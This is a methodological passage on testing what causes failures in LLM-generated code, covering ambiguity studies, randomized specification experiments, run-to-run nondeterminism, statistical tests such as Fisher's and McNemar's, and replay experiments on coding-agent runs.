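| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.1% | −8.8 | −0.4 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 41.2% | −6.7 | +0.2 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | −29.1 | −28.7 | −30.1 | −29.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.9% | −4.3 | 0.0 | −10.1 | −2.3 |

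GPT-4 lost about 29 points with every type of ambiguity, even ambiguous grammar, which barely affected four of the other models. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a strong model can be especially sensitive to ambiguity. But a nearly constant loss seems more likely to come from something all four rewrites share, or from a difference in how the GPT-4 runs were carried out. On the HumanEval+ tasks, GPT-4 lost only 4 to 13 points. Excluding GPT-4 reduces the average loss across the whole benchmark from 7.2 points to 4.2.

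A placebo would help here, with DeepSeek-V3 rewriting each task in the same way but keeping it clear. Rewriting alone could raise or lower the pass rate, since vaguer wording sometimes fixes the code.

Disagreement among a model's five programs is better evidence that ambiguity had an effect. On HumanEval+, the share of pairs of programs that got different test results rose from 14% to 28% for GPT-4 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen-2.5-Coder. This would happen if some of a model's programs followed one reading and some followed the other.

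Not all the failures are clearly coding errors. One original task is to compute the product of a number's odd digits, and the version with a missing detail specifies "the product of the digits". A program that multiplies every digit follows that instruction but fails the tests, which still expect the product of only the odd digits. In such cases, removing the detail has changed the task, and the lower pass rate measures how often the model's code did not meet a requirement that the researchers had deleted.

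The clear versions are sometimes ambiguous too. In the HumanEval task that Gemini misread because of the function name `remove_duplicates`, Orchid changes the description to "remove duplicate occurrences" and keeps the name. The original already contained one misleading cue, so the test measures the effect of adding another.

### Assigning the factor at random

In all these experiments, the model could attempt the same task with and without the factor. This doesn't work when the factor is something a person does, such as writing a detailed specification before using the model, because someone who has thought through every edge case can't then attempt the task as though they hadn't. Different people have to work under each condition, and if they choose which, the more careful programmers may choose to write the detailed specifications.

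Random assignment removes this confounder. A coin toss doesn't depend on how careful or skilled someone is, so on average the groups will have the same mix of people, even in traits nobody measured. In the earlier notation, P(fail | X) then equals P(fail | do(X)), apart from chance differences between the groups.

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) randomly assigned 72 developers to six groups of 12, balanced on Python skill and experience with language models. All the developers had taken courses in writing requirements. Each group had one of three levels of specification and one of two tasks, either suggesting free meeting times or checking whether a set of requests could be met from limited resources.

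At the lowest level, people prompted the model, the free version of ChatGPT-4o, without filling in a template first. At the middle level, they first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The fuller template also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), behaviour the program must not show, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid results. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each person's program. The percentages in the table are the shares of tests of each kind that failed.

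| | No template | Light template | Fuller template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures out of 33 | 21.5 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| Omitted constraint | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Broken invariant | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
| Unsupported assumption | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Edge case | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Choice between valid results | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the fuller one by 47.2%. Among the common types, broken invariants fell most (66.1%), followed by unsupported assumptions (59.5%). The differences among the three groups are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The reported statistics imply that people within a group typically differed from its average by about five failures, compared with a gap of ten between the fuller template and no template.

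A second analysis, using a model designed for counts that vary widely, was less decisive. The estimated number of failures with the fuller template was 0.48 times the number without one (95% interval 0.24 to 0.93), but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.205). The interval is much wider than a spread of five failures would suggest, so the model probably allowed for more variation than there was.

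### The template and its parts

The random assignment supports the claim that requiring these developers to fill in the template led to programs that failed fewer hidden tests, but it doesn't show which part of the template helped. Onagh and Nayebi compared specifications with and without each element and describe the results as associations. The strongest was for functional requirements, which state what the program must do. Programs whose specifications included them had 2.80 times the odds of passing a hidden test.

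That figure probably just reflects the difference between the two templates. From the group averages, the odds of passing were also 2.80 times as high with the fuller template as with the light one. The two numbers would match if everyone with the fuller template listed functional requirements and nobody with the light one did. Invariants and prohibited behaviour have the same odds ratio (2.62) and interval, presumably because the same people wrote both, so the data can't separate their effects.

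Acceptance criteria seem to do harm, with an odds ratio of 0.37. Onagh and Nayebi suggest that people wrote them more often in harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the light template has a field for acceptance criteria and the fuller one, as printed in the paper, does not. To find out which elements matter, researchers could toss a coin for each field, separately for each developer, to decide whether that developer's template includes it. About half of the 72 developers would then have any given field, and the presence of one field would no longer predict the presence of another.

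Even the effect of the whole template has several possible explanations. Filling it in takes time, makes people plan, and produces text they can put into a prompt. Onagh and Nayebi therefore attribute the result to "explicit specification work" rather than to wording alone. The result hardly changed when they adjusted for the number and length of prompts. But people wrote those prompts after receiving their template, so prompting may be part of how the template works, much as code length was in the study of code smells.

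Among people with a template, those who carried more of their specification into their prompts had fewer failures (14.1 compared with 19.5). The amount they carried over was not randomly assigned, and people with the fuller template carried over more, so this comparison partly repeats the one between templates. A more direct test would give the model the finished specifications without any further input from the people who wrote them. If the fuller specifications still led to better programs, that would show that the text itself matters, not just the thinking behind it.

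### Hidden tests and unstated rules

Random assignment can't correct a flaw in the measurement. Onagh and Nayebi based the hidden tests partly on the task descriptions and partly on "plausible domain rules" that the descriptions leave out. The meeting task, for instance, refers to "typical working hours" but gives no start or end time. If a test is written for a workday that starts at nine, a sensible program that uses eight will fail it. Only one of the 72 developers passed all 33 tests.

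The comparison between groups is still fair, because everyone working on a task faced the same tests. But the fields of the fuller template closely match the kinds of failure the tests cover, so the template pointed people towards the sort of rule being tested. Part of the 47.2% may therefore reflect better guesses about what the researchers had in mind. Limiting the tests to rules that the description states or clearly implies would show how much of the improvement remains.

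The size of the effect may also differ with models newer than GPT-4o. A stronger model might handle edge cases without being told, which would make the template less useful, but it might also follow a long list of constraints more reliably, which would make the template more useful. No model can work out an arbitrary rule, such as the hour at which meetings may start, from a description that doesn't specify it.

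## Separating an effect from random variation between runs

Placebo edits and random assignment help rule out other causes, but they don't remove random variation between runs. If a model's code fails with one prompt and passes with another, the difference may be due only to chance, because the model can write different code each time it gets the same prompt.

### Why the same prompt gives different code

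At ordinary temperatures, the variation comes from the random draw of tokens. A temperature of zero removes the draw, because the software then always takes the most likely token, but the code can still vary between runs, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to GPT-3.5 five times. At temperature zero, no test produced the same output from all five programs for 18% of the HumanEval problems and 44% of those in CodeContests, a harder collection. At the default temperature of 1, the shares were 48% and 76%.

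The differences between runs turned out to come mostly from arithmetic, though nobody was sure of the reason at the time. Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the code then continues from a different beginning.

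The order of the additions can depend on other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the software divides up the sums. According to Thinking Machines, an identical batch would give identical results, but users of a hosted service can't see or control how busy it is. Some models, called mixtures of experts, send each token through only a few of their parts. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of parts can also depend on what else is in the batch.

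*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) isolated the effect of batching by running the same texts through a small model twice on their own and then in batches of 32. The two solo runs always agreed on the most likely next token. Batching changed that token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all of them places where the top tokens were almost equally likely. Such rare changes add up over a long answer. Without the training method being tested, 53.8% of the answers to a set of maths problems differed somewhere between the two conditions. For another model, batch size made no difference when the input was 512 tokens long, but it did at 384. A researcher who finds identical outputs for one prompt therefore can't assume that a longer or shorter edited version will behave the same way.

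Hardware also affects pass rates. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of the pass rate was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and below 0.4 with 32-bit numbers, which round less.

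Hosted models vary widely in how repeatable their code is, and differences in the code may or may not change the test results. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) requested the same data structure 50 times at temperature zero. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 50 identical Python programs, while Mistral Medium wrote 50 different ones, all of which passed the tests they contained. In Rust, only 31 of Mistral Medium's 50 programs compiled and passed.

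Small differences have more time to grow in a coding agent's run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 setups ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each setup's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. On one Django task, two temperature-zero runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

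Researchers who run a model themselves can remove much of this variation with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such an option for SGLang, a program for running models. Users of hosted services have less control because the provider chooses the software.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change a model's performance, so a cause confirmed at zero may have a different effect in ordinary use. One model in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Keeping the ordinary temperature and repeating the runs is usually better, and Yuan and colleagues recommend this when there is enough computing power.

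### Failures that pass on a second try

Random variation is especially misleading when a researcher studies only failures. Suppose 100 tasks each have a 70% chance of passing. About 30 fail on the first try. If the researcher makes an edit that has no effect and runs those 30 again, about 21 will pass (30 × 0.7), and the edit will seem to have repaired 70% of the failures.

This is regression to the mean. Results selected because they were bad are partly due to bad luck, which doesn't carry over to the next run. Likewise, about 21 of the 70 tasks that passed would fail on a rerun. Rerunning every task would therefore still give about 70 passes, but someone who reruns only the failures would miss the tasks that went from passing to failing.

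If p is each task's chance of passing, the share of failures that an edit with no effect appears to repair is

apparent repair rate = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p), summed over the tasks.

The researcher has to rerun the unedited prompts to measure how often failed tasks pass on a second try, because this rate can't be calculated from the average pass rate alone. If, of 100 tasks, 60 always pass, 20 pass half the time and 20 never pass, the average is still 70% and about 30 tasks fail on the first run. Only about five of those (17%) pass on a rerun, because the model can't do 20 of them.

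*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares feedback with plain reruns on 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks, allowing up to three new attempts per failure. Plain reruns repaired 6.9% of the failures, compared with 4.3% when the agents first reflected on their failed answer and 3.7% when a separate agent criticised it. Without the plain reruns, both kinds of feedback would have looked modestly useful. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed, even at temperature zero.

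Researchers can avoid the problem by using the original failure only to choose the task. They should then compare only new programs, some generated from the original prompt and some from the edited one.

### A test on one task

Suppose a program generated from the anagram question fails once. A researcher then generates 20 new programs from the original question and 20 from a version that rewords "same characters". Four programs pass with the original wording and 13 pass with the new wording.

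difference = 13/20 − 4/20 = 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45

standard error = √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.139

95% interval = 0.45 ± 1.96 × 0.139, or about 0.18 to 0.72

The standard error is how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the researcher repeated the whole experiment. This simple interval is rough for groups of 20. Newcombe's method, which combines a Wilson interval for each pass rate, is better for small groups and gives 0.14 to 0.66. The edit probably helps, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest improvement to a very large one.

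Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a result if the edit did nothing. Of the 40 programs, 17 passed. With a useless edit, those 17 passes would fall between the two groups as if someone had dealt them out at random. The probability that four or fewer would land in the original group is

Σ C(20, k) × C(20, 17 − k) / C(40, 17), summed over k from 0 to 4, ≈ 0.0048,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.0095. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

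The same calculation works for the targeted edit against the placebo, and that comparison matters more for a claim about the phrase itself.

### Several candidate causes

A researcher often has more than one possible cause to test. If someone tests six edits that have no effect, the chance that at least one gets a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For six tests, the threshold is 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.0083, and the result for the anagram phrase (0.0095) no longer meets it.

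Holm's correction is a little less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5 and so on, stopping at the first one that misses its threshold. If the phrase's p-value of 0.0095 is the smallest of the six, it still misses the first threshold, which is about 0.0083. If another cause has met that threshold, the phrase's p-value only has to be below 0.01, and it is. The count of six must include any edits the researcher tried but left out of the paper.

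A phrase that misses the threshold may still cause errors. The researcher can generate new programs for that one cause and test them at 0.05, because there is then only one hypothesis. The new calculation should exclude the old programs, because the largest of six observed differences is probably inflated by chance, as is the failure rate of a task chosen for failing. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to choose repairs for failed agents, scored each chosen repair only on runs that weren't used to choose it.

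### Pairing by task

To support a general claim, the researcher needs many tasks and should run each one with both prompts, so that the easy tasks don't end up mostly with one prompt. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Qwen3.6-27B solved 69 of them from the description alone and 74 when the prompt also contained tests.

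McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed, and compares the number of repairs with the number of breakages. If the tests in the prompt made no difference, repairs and breakages would be equally likely. Liang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.458, which corresponds to 17 repairs and 12 breakages. A fair coin tossed 29 times gives a split at least that uneven 46% of the time, so a gain of five tasks is weak evidence of an effect. Rerunning the unchanged description-only prompts raised the number of tasks solved by four, from 69 to 73, and only 44 of the 175 answers were the same in both runs.

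Generating several programs per task makes the pass rate for each task more precise, but it does not add tasks. A thousand programs for the anagram question would show how the phrase affects that question and almost nothing about ambiguous phrases elsewhere. If T is the number of tasks and m the number of programs per task for each prompt, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√(s² / T + v / (T × m)).

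Here s is how much the true effect varies from task to task, and v is the chance variation within a task. Suppose s is 0.30 and v is 0.49, which is about right for pass rates near 50% and 60%. Each row of the table uses 400 programs in total.

| Tasks | Programs per task for each prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10.7 points |
| 40 | 5 | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 1 | 5.4 points |

With ten tasks, the standard error would be 9.5 points even with an unlimited number of programs. Treating the 400 programs from ten tasks as independent would give about 5 points, which greatly understates the uncertainty.

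Tasks can also resemble one another. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues wrote six versions of each of 20 kinds of ambiguous request. One kind was to remove duplicates from a list without saying whether to keep the original order or sort the result. They changed only the expected outputs in the prompt's examples and checked whether the program changed to match. Qwen3.8-27B followed both sets of outputs in 65.8% of cases, and this figure was stable for these requests, ranging only from 65.0% to 66.7% across three runs. The figure for other requests is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 47.5% to 83.1%, calculated by resampling the 20 kinds of request instead of the 120 versions.

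A program's unit tests are not independent attempts either. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pass@k* against treating them that way when calculating pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. If someone uses the number of tests in the formula instead of the number of attempts, a program that passes four of its ten tests scores 0.976 and one that passes two of five scores 1.000, even though both programs failed.

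### How many programs and tasks

A short calculation beforehand shows whether an experiment can detect the effect it is looking for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in pass rate from p₁ to p₂ on one task, the number of programs for each prompt should be about

n = (z + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value of z is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 2.64 for 0.0083.

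| Change in pass rate | Programs per prompt, one cause | Programs per prompt, six causes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 65% | 16 | 24 |
| 20% to 40% | 79 | 122 |
| 20% to 30% | 291 | 449 |

Fisher's test needs a few more runs than the table shows, about 20 per prompt in the top row when testing one cause. The invented anagram experiment was therefore large enough to test one suspected cause with a large effect, but too small to test six.

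When each prompt is used to generate one program per task, the number of tasks needed depends on how many switch between passing and failing. If an edit repairs 10% of all tasks and breaks 5%, McNemar's test needs about 470 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly three times as many as HumanEval contains. Studies that start from failed attempts can quickly run short of tasks. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) compared retries on real Python bugs with and without a record of the failed attempt. Its stronger model failed 85 of 450 first attempts, and these failures came from only 32 tasks. The record raised the success rate of retries by 10.6 points compared with a plain retry, but the confidence interval extended about 19 points either way and so included zero.

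Agents need more repetition because their results vary more between runs, and each run also costs more. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two setups on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine full runs of each, while detecting a one-point difference takes 36. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

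### What a fixed seed does

A seed is the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random numbers used to draw tokens. With the same seed, prompt, software and hardware, and no interference from batching, the model writes the same program again. This lets other people reproduce a particular failure and lets the researcher check that a later change in the code isn't just a new draw. (Restoring a coding agent's run partway through raises further problems with random numbers, which the next section covers.)

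Using the same random seed for both prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the suspected phrase. Any edit, even a placebo, slightly changes the token probabilities, so the same random number can select a different token. Once that happens, the remaining random numbers apply to different choices.

With a single seed, researchers also can't tell how much the result depends on chance. Twenty runs with the same seed may produce 20 copies of one program, which count as one observation. Using 20 different seeds for each prompt gives 20 observations, and the experiment is just as reproducible if the seeds are recorded.

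At temperature zero, the model does not sample randomly, so the seed has no effect. Liang and colleagues fixed the seed at this setting and changed only the order of the tasks between runs. For Qwen3.8-27B on LiveCodeBench, the effect of adding expected outputs to the example inputs was +5.1 points in the first run, +2.3 in the second and −2.9 in the third. Anyone who had stopped after one run could have reported a clear benefit or a clear harm.

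### What to decide before the first run

Most of these safeguards fail if the researcher makes the choices after seeing the results. Before generating any code, the researcher should write down:

- the tasks, and the rule for choosing them;
- the exact wording of the targeted and placebo edits;
- the number of programs for each task and prompt;
- the main outcome, such as whether the program makes the predicted error, and the test that will compare it;
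- the rule for stopping, and for dealing with runs that crash or never finish.

Stopping a test as soon as the result looks significant makes false positives more likely. If a researcher checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops once the p-value falls below 0.05, an edit with no effect has roughly a 14% chance of appearing to work, instead of 5%. The researcher can avoid this by running the planned number of programs regardless of the early results, or by setting a stricter threshold for each check in advance.

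The plan should also run the original and edited prompts in random order over the same period. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that a hosted model's version, load and request routing can change at any time. If all the original prompts run on Monday and all the edited ones on Friday, a change in between could look like an effect of the edit.

Providers can also retire a hosted model before a study is finished. *CausalVerify* (2026), which tests whether language models can carry out causal analyses, planned a repair attempt for each of the 162 failures on one set of tasks and fixed the design before making any calls. By then, one model had been retired, which ruled out 20 attempts, and one other call never returned. The paper lists all 21 and bases its repair rate on the remaining 141. If more runs are missing for one prompt than for the other, leaving them out can by itself create a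 difference in the results, so a study should report the number missing for each prompt.

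## Testing causes within a coding agent's run

A coding agent can take dozens of steps before it submits a repair, so the cause of a failure could lie in many places. Each step can also affect later ones by changing the project's files or the history of actions and results that the model reads before choosing its next action. In the matplotlib failure described earlier, the agent edited the code that displays a figure, whereas the developers changed what the program saves. The agent may have settled on the display code long before it edited anything, perhaps when it chose which file to open.

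Researchers often pick out the decisive step by reading the trajectory. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) reviewed 263 failures and labelled each with the earliest mistake that seemed to explain the result. In a replay experiment, the researcher instead restores the run to an earlier point, lets the agent continue from there with and without a change, and compares the results.

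### Restoring a run

A test of one suspected step has four parts:

1. Rebuild the files, the running programs and the message history as they were just before the step.
2. Change one thing, such as the agent's action or the result it saw.
3. Let the agent continue to the end many times, and run the task's tests on each final version of the code.
4. Do the same from the same point with nothing changed, and compare the pass rates.

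The unchanged continuations serve the same purpose as reruns of an unedited prompt.

One way to rebuild the files is to rerun the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. After each command, they compared its output and the set of changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. They dropped a run at the first mismatch, which left 70 of 94 runs (74%). The dropped runs printed values that vary each time, so the results apply only to tasks that behave predictably.

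### Redrawing a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an open-source tool for such experiments with five ways to intervene. In an invented run based on the matplotlib failure, an agent lists the project's files, runs the failing test, decides that the display code is at fault, edits that code and submits a patch that fails. The five operations could apply to this run as follows.

| Operation | Example |
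|---|---|
| Redraw an action | Let the model choose step 3 again from the same history |
| Force an action | Make the agent inspect the saving code at step 3 |
| Replace a result | Remove a line about screens from the test output at step 2 |
| Edit the history | Delete an earlier remark about the display code |
| Change the model | Have a different model take over from step 3 |

Redrawing an action measures how often the run would end differently if the agent chose again at that point. It requires no theory about what the agent should have done. The other four operations test more specific claims.

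To look for the responsible step, Shah keeps everything before a step unchanged, redraws that step and lets the agent finish, then repeats this for every other step. But the agent also makes all its later choices again, so redrawing a harmless first step can make the run succeed by giving the agent another chance at the third. In the invented run, 20 continuations from each point might give these results.

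| Step redrawn | What the agent originally did | Passes out of 20 | 95% interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the files | 11 | 35% to 75% |
| 2 | Ran the failing test | 12 | 40% to 80% |
| 3 | Decided the display code was at fault | 11 | 35% to 75% |
| 4 | Edited the display code | 1 | 0% to 15% |
| 5 | Submitted the patch | 0 | 0% |

The original run failed, so each pass rate is also the estimated effect of redrawing that step. Step 2 has the largest effect, but the agent ran the failing test at that step, which was sensible. Shah chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Here that is step 3, the last step where redrawing reliably helps.

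The step this rule chooses depends on how many continuations the researcher runs. If redrawing step 4 led to five passes in 100 continuations instead of one in 20, the interval would be about 1% to 10%. Because that excludes zero, the rule would choose step 4, even though the agent had already lost most of its chance of passing. Looking for the largest fall in the pass rate avoids this problem. The rate falls from 55% just before step 3 to 5% just after it, and measuring the 5% more precisely wouldn't change which step has the largest fall.

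Either way, redrawing identifies a step without explaining what was wrong with it. When the agent redraws step 3, it may choose a different file, but it may also read more code or write a longer plan. To test whether the choice of file mattered, the researcher could force the agent to inspect the saving code in some continuations and an unrelated file in others.

Shah validated the method only on small simulated processes with known causes. In one with three steps, the method correctly identified the middle step as decisive. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and Shah divided the responsibility between them using Shapley values (see the section on joint causes). These checks show that the calculations work when the simulated process fits the assumptions, but not how well the method finds causes in a real agent's run, where there may be 60 steps and no known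 answer to compare with. His demonstrations also used mock tools, and he leaves tools with real side effects out of scope.

### Where failed runs lose their chance of success

Shen and colleagues took measurements of this kind on real coding tasks. For each point in a failed run, they estimated V, the probability that the agent would succeed if it continued from there with its remaining steps. The loss at a step is then

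drop = V before the step − V after the step.

In a failed run, V ends at zero, so the drops add up to the pass rate at the start. In the invented example, the drops are −5, 5, 50, 5 and 0 points. They add up to 55 points, and step 3 accounts for 50 of them.

Their main agent used the model Qwen3.6-27B and attempted each of 150 tasks eight times. It always solved 77 tasks and never solved 28. A run can't lose its chance of success on a task the agent never solves, so they studied the 21 tasks with two to six successes. They measured 47 failed runs from these tasks, using an average of 331 continuations per run.

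The largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, most often while the agent was only reading. On matplotlib-25960, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from before that search succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it.

Four language models also read each run and marked the first mistake. The pass rate did not drop at 107 (66%) of the 162 steps they marked, and only seven were the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A person with a software engineering background read a subset of the runs and marked mistakes. Shen and colleagues tested ten of those steps, and the pass rate did not drop at five. *VERSE* (2026), a separate replay study, also reports that reading a trajectory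 identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the failing step.

The 66% is probably somewhat too high, because many of these comparisons used as few as 16 continuations on each side. If a step really lowered the pass rate from 30% to 20%, an experiment of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. The number of exact matches is also low partly because the task is hard. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's chance of passing fell gradually, with no single step responsible for most of the drop. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating the whole measurement, the simulated repeats identified the right step only 28% of the time.

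The point after which success becomes very unlikely is easier to establish. The researchers called a step the point of no return if they could be fairly confident that the pass rate was at most 15% from there on, and they found such a step in each of the 47 runs. But a late drop in the pass rate can also come from the 100-step limit, since a continuation from step 80 gets only 20 more steps. Almost a third of the continuations ran out of steps. The researchers repeated part of the measurement for ten runs, allowing the full 100 steps from each point, and the largest drop moved by more than three steps in four of them.

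### Replacing a step with a corrected one

An agent that regenerates a step may make the same choice again, so *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write three corrected versions of each step in a failed run. The later steps run again after each replacement, and the step counts as responsible if at least one version makes the run pass. On MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, the method repaired 201 of 488 failed runs (41.2%).

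Allowing three tries per step again makes a lucky pass more likely. If each try had a 20% chance of passing, at least one of the three would pass 49% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues report no continuations that kept the original step, so some of the 201 repairs may be due to chance. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer without looking for a responsible step, repaired 80.3% of its failures on the same benchmark.

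Bonagiri and colleagues point out that their repairs change less of the original answer. This helps developers, but a small repair can still work for a reason unrelated to the original mistake. Their precision score isn't an independent check either, because it counts a flagged step as correct if replacing it repaired the run, which is also why the method flagged it.

The runs on MBPP are also very short. The agent thinks about the problem, writes the code and runs the tests. Replacing the code-writing step with a corrected version repairs the program, so a pass shows only that the faulty code caused the test failure, which was already clear. To find out why the agent wrote that code, the researcher has to change an earlier step and let the agent write the code itself.

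The prompt for writing corrections included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Access to the answer doesn't explain the MBPP result, because a higher share of corrections worked without it (61%) than with it (54%). But on a set of hard web-search questions, the share fell from 63% to 41% without the answer. On the three benchmarks other than MBPP, a language model predicted whether a correction would work, so those interventions were not run.

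*VERSE* is stricter and counts a repair only if a second replay also solves the task. A repair with a 20% chance of passing each replay by luck would pass both 4% of the time. Even so, success measures only whether the intervention works. An effective intervention need not occur at the earliest cause of the failure, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes about its own scoring.

### Planting an error in a successful run

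In an insertion test, the researcher supplies the error and so doesn't have to guess what went wrong. The largest collection of these tests is *Who&When Pro* (2026), which contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks that cover much more than coding. To make each failed run, the researchers exactly replayed the beginning of a successful run, inserted one error and let the agent continue. The collection contains only errors that changed the result from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses it to train a method for finding faulty steps.

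Each run therefore has a known planted error, which is better evidence than a reader's label. But the collection leaves out the runs that recovered, so it doesn't show how often such an error leads to failure. A single failure after the error also doesn't show how much the error mattered, since the agent might have failed from that point anyway. Continuing the original run from there many times without the error would measure how often that happens.

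Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones. In ALFAgent, one part of the collection, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the agent's written reasoning stops in a way that reveals where the error is. Small models trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning after the point where it had stopped. The number of runs may also overstate the amount of evidence. *CatchBench* (2026) left the collection out of its benchmark partly because the released data did not identify which failures came from the same original run, so it could not treat the failures as independent.

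Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, planted errors in systems where several agents write requirements, designs and plans before one of them writes the code. They mainly tested MetaGPT, a widely used system of this kind, and divided its documents into 12 parts. For each problem the system had solved, they had a language model rewrite one part to be plausible but wrong, and checked whether the final code still passed. They then tried combinations of up to five parts.

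Errors in the problem statement and the data structures did the most damage overall. Both parts ranked among the five most important in all 12 model-benchmark pairs. The choice of programming language mattered mostly in combination with other errors. In 78.8% of the harmful combinations that included it, changing the language alone did not make the code fail.

Lyu and colleagues then tested whether this ranking helped repair 216 natural failures. In each case, they clarified and expanded three parts of the documents and ran the system again.

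| Parts improved | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Three chosen at random | 27.8% |
| The three written first | 36.6% |
| The three longest | 39.4% |
| The three most important in the planted-error tests | 73.6% |

The random choice is a control, because those cases also got a new run and the same amount of editing. The gap between 27.8% and 73.6% is good evidence that the top-ranked parts influence the code more. It is weaker evidence that those parts contained the original mistakes, since a fuller explanation of the problem could help an agent overcome a mistake elsewhere.

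In an earlier check, the researchers judged that flawed documents had caused 83 of 100 failures. They corrected the documents by hand, and 78 of the 83 (94%) then passed. This rate is higher than 73.6% but is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not compare the corrections with other edits, and a person who corrects a design may also give the system part of the solution.

### Changing the files the agent inherits

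The effects of an agent's mistake can remain in the files even if the agent has no record of making it. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 304 bugs from 54 Python projects, grouped into 100 sequences of related bugs. In the reset condition, the agent started each bug with the developers' own repairs for all the earlier ones in the sequence. In the inherited condition, it worked on the files left by its earlier attempts but started a new conversation for each bug. In a third condition, it kept both its files and the conversation.

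Agents solved 58.9% of bugs in the reset repositories and 36.5% in the inherited ones, averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the conversation. Keeping the conversation along with the inherited repository made almost no difference (36.9%).

| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset files | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Inherited files, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
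| Inherited files and conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The three rates are nearly the same for the first bug, as expected when there is nothing to inherit. The agent did better on the later bugs with reset files, so those bugs were not harder in themselves. The decline therefore comes from the state of the repository, though for this model the conversation offset some of it.

This is strong evidence that earlier changes affect later repairs, but three features of the design may have widened the gap. Jin and colleagues kept only sequences in which another model had solved more than half the bugs with reset files, so they chose tasks that suited that condition. The reset repositories also contained the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which an agent could read for clues. Some later tests may depend on work that no bug report asked for. In one sequence from the medical imaging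 project MONAI, the agent changed the two files named in the report, while the developers' repair changed five. A test for a later bug then failed because of the missing changes, even though the agent had made the right change for that bug.

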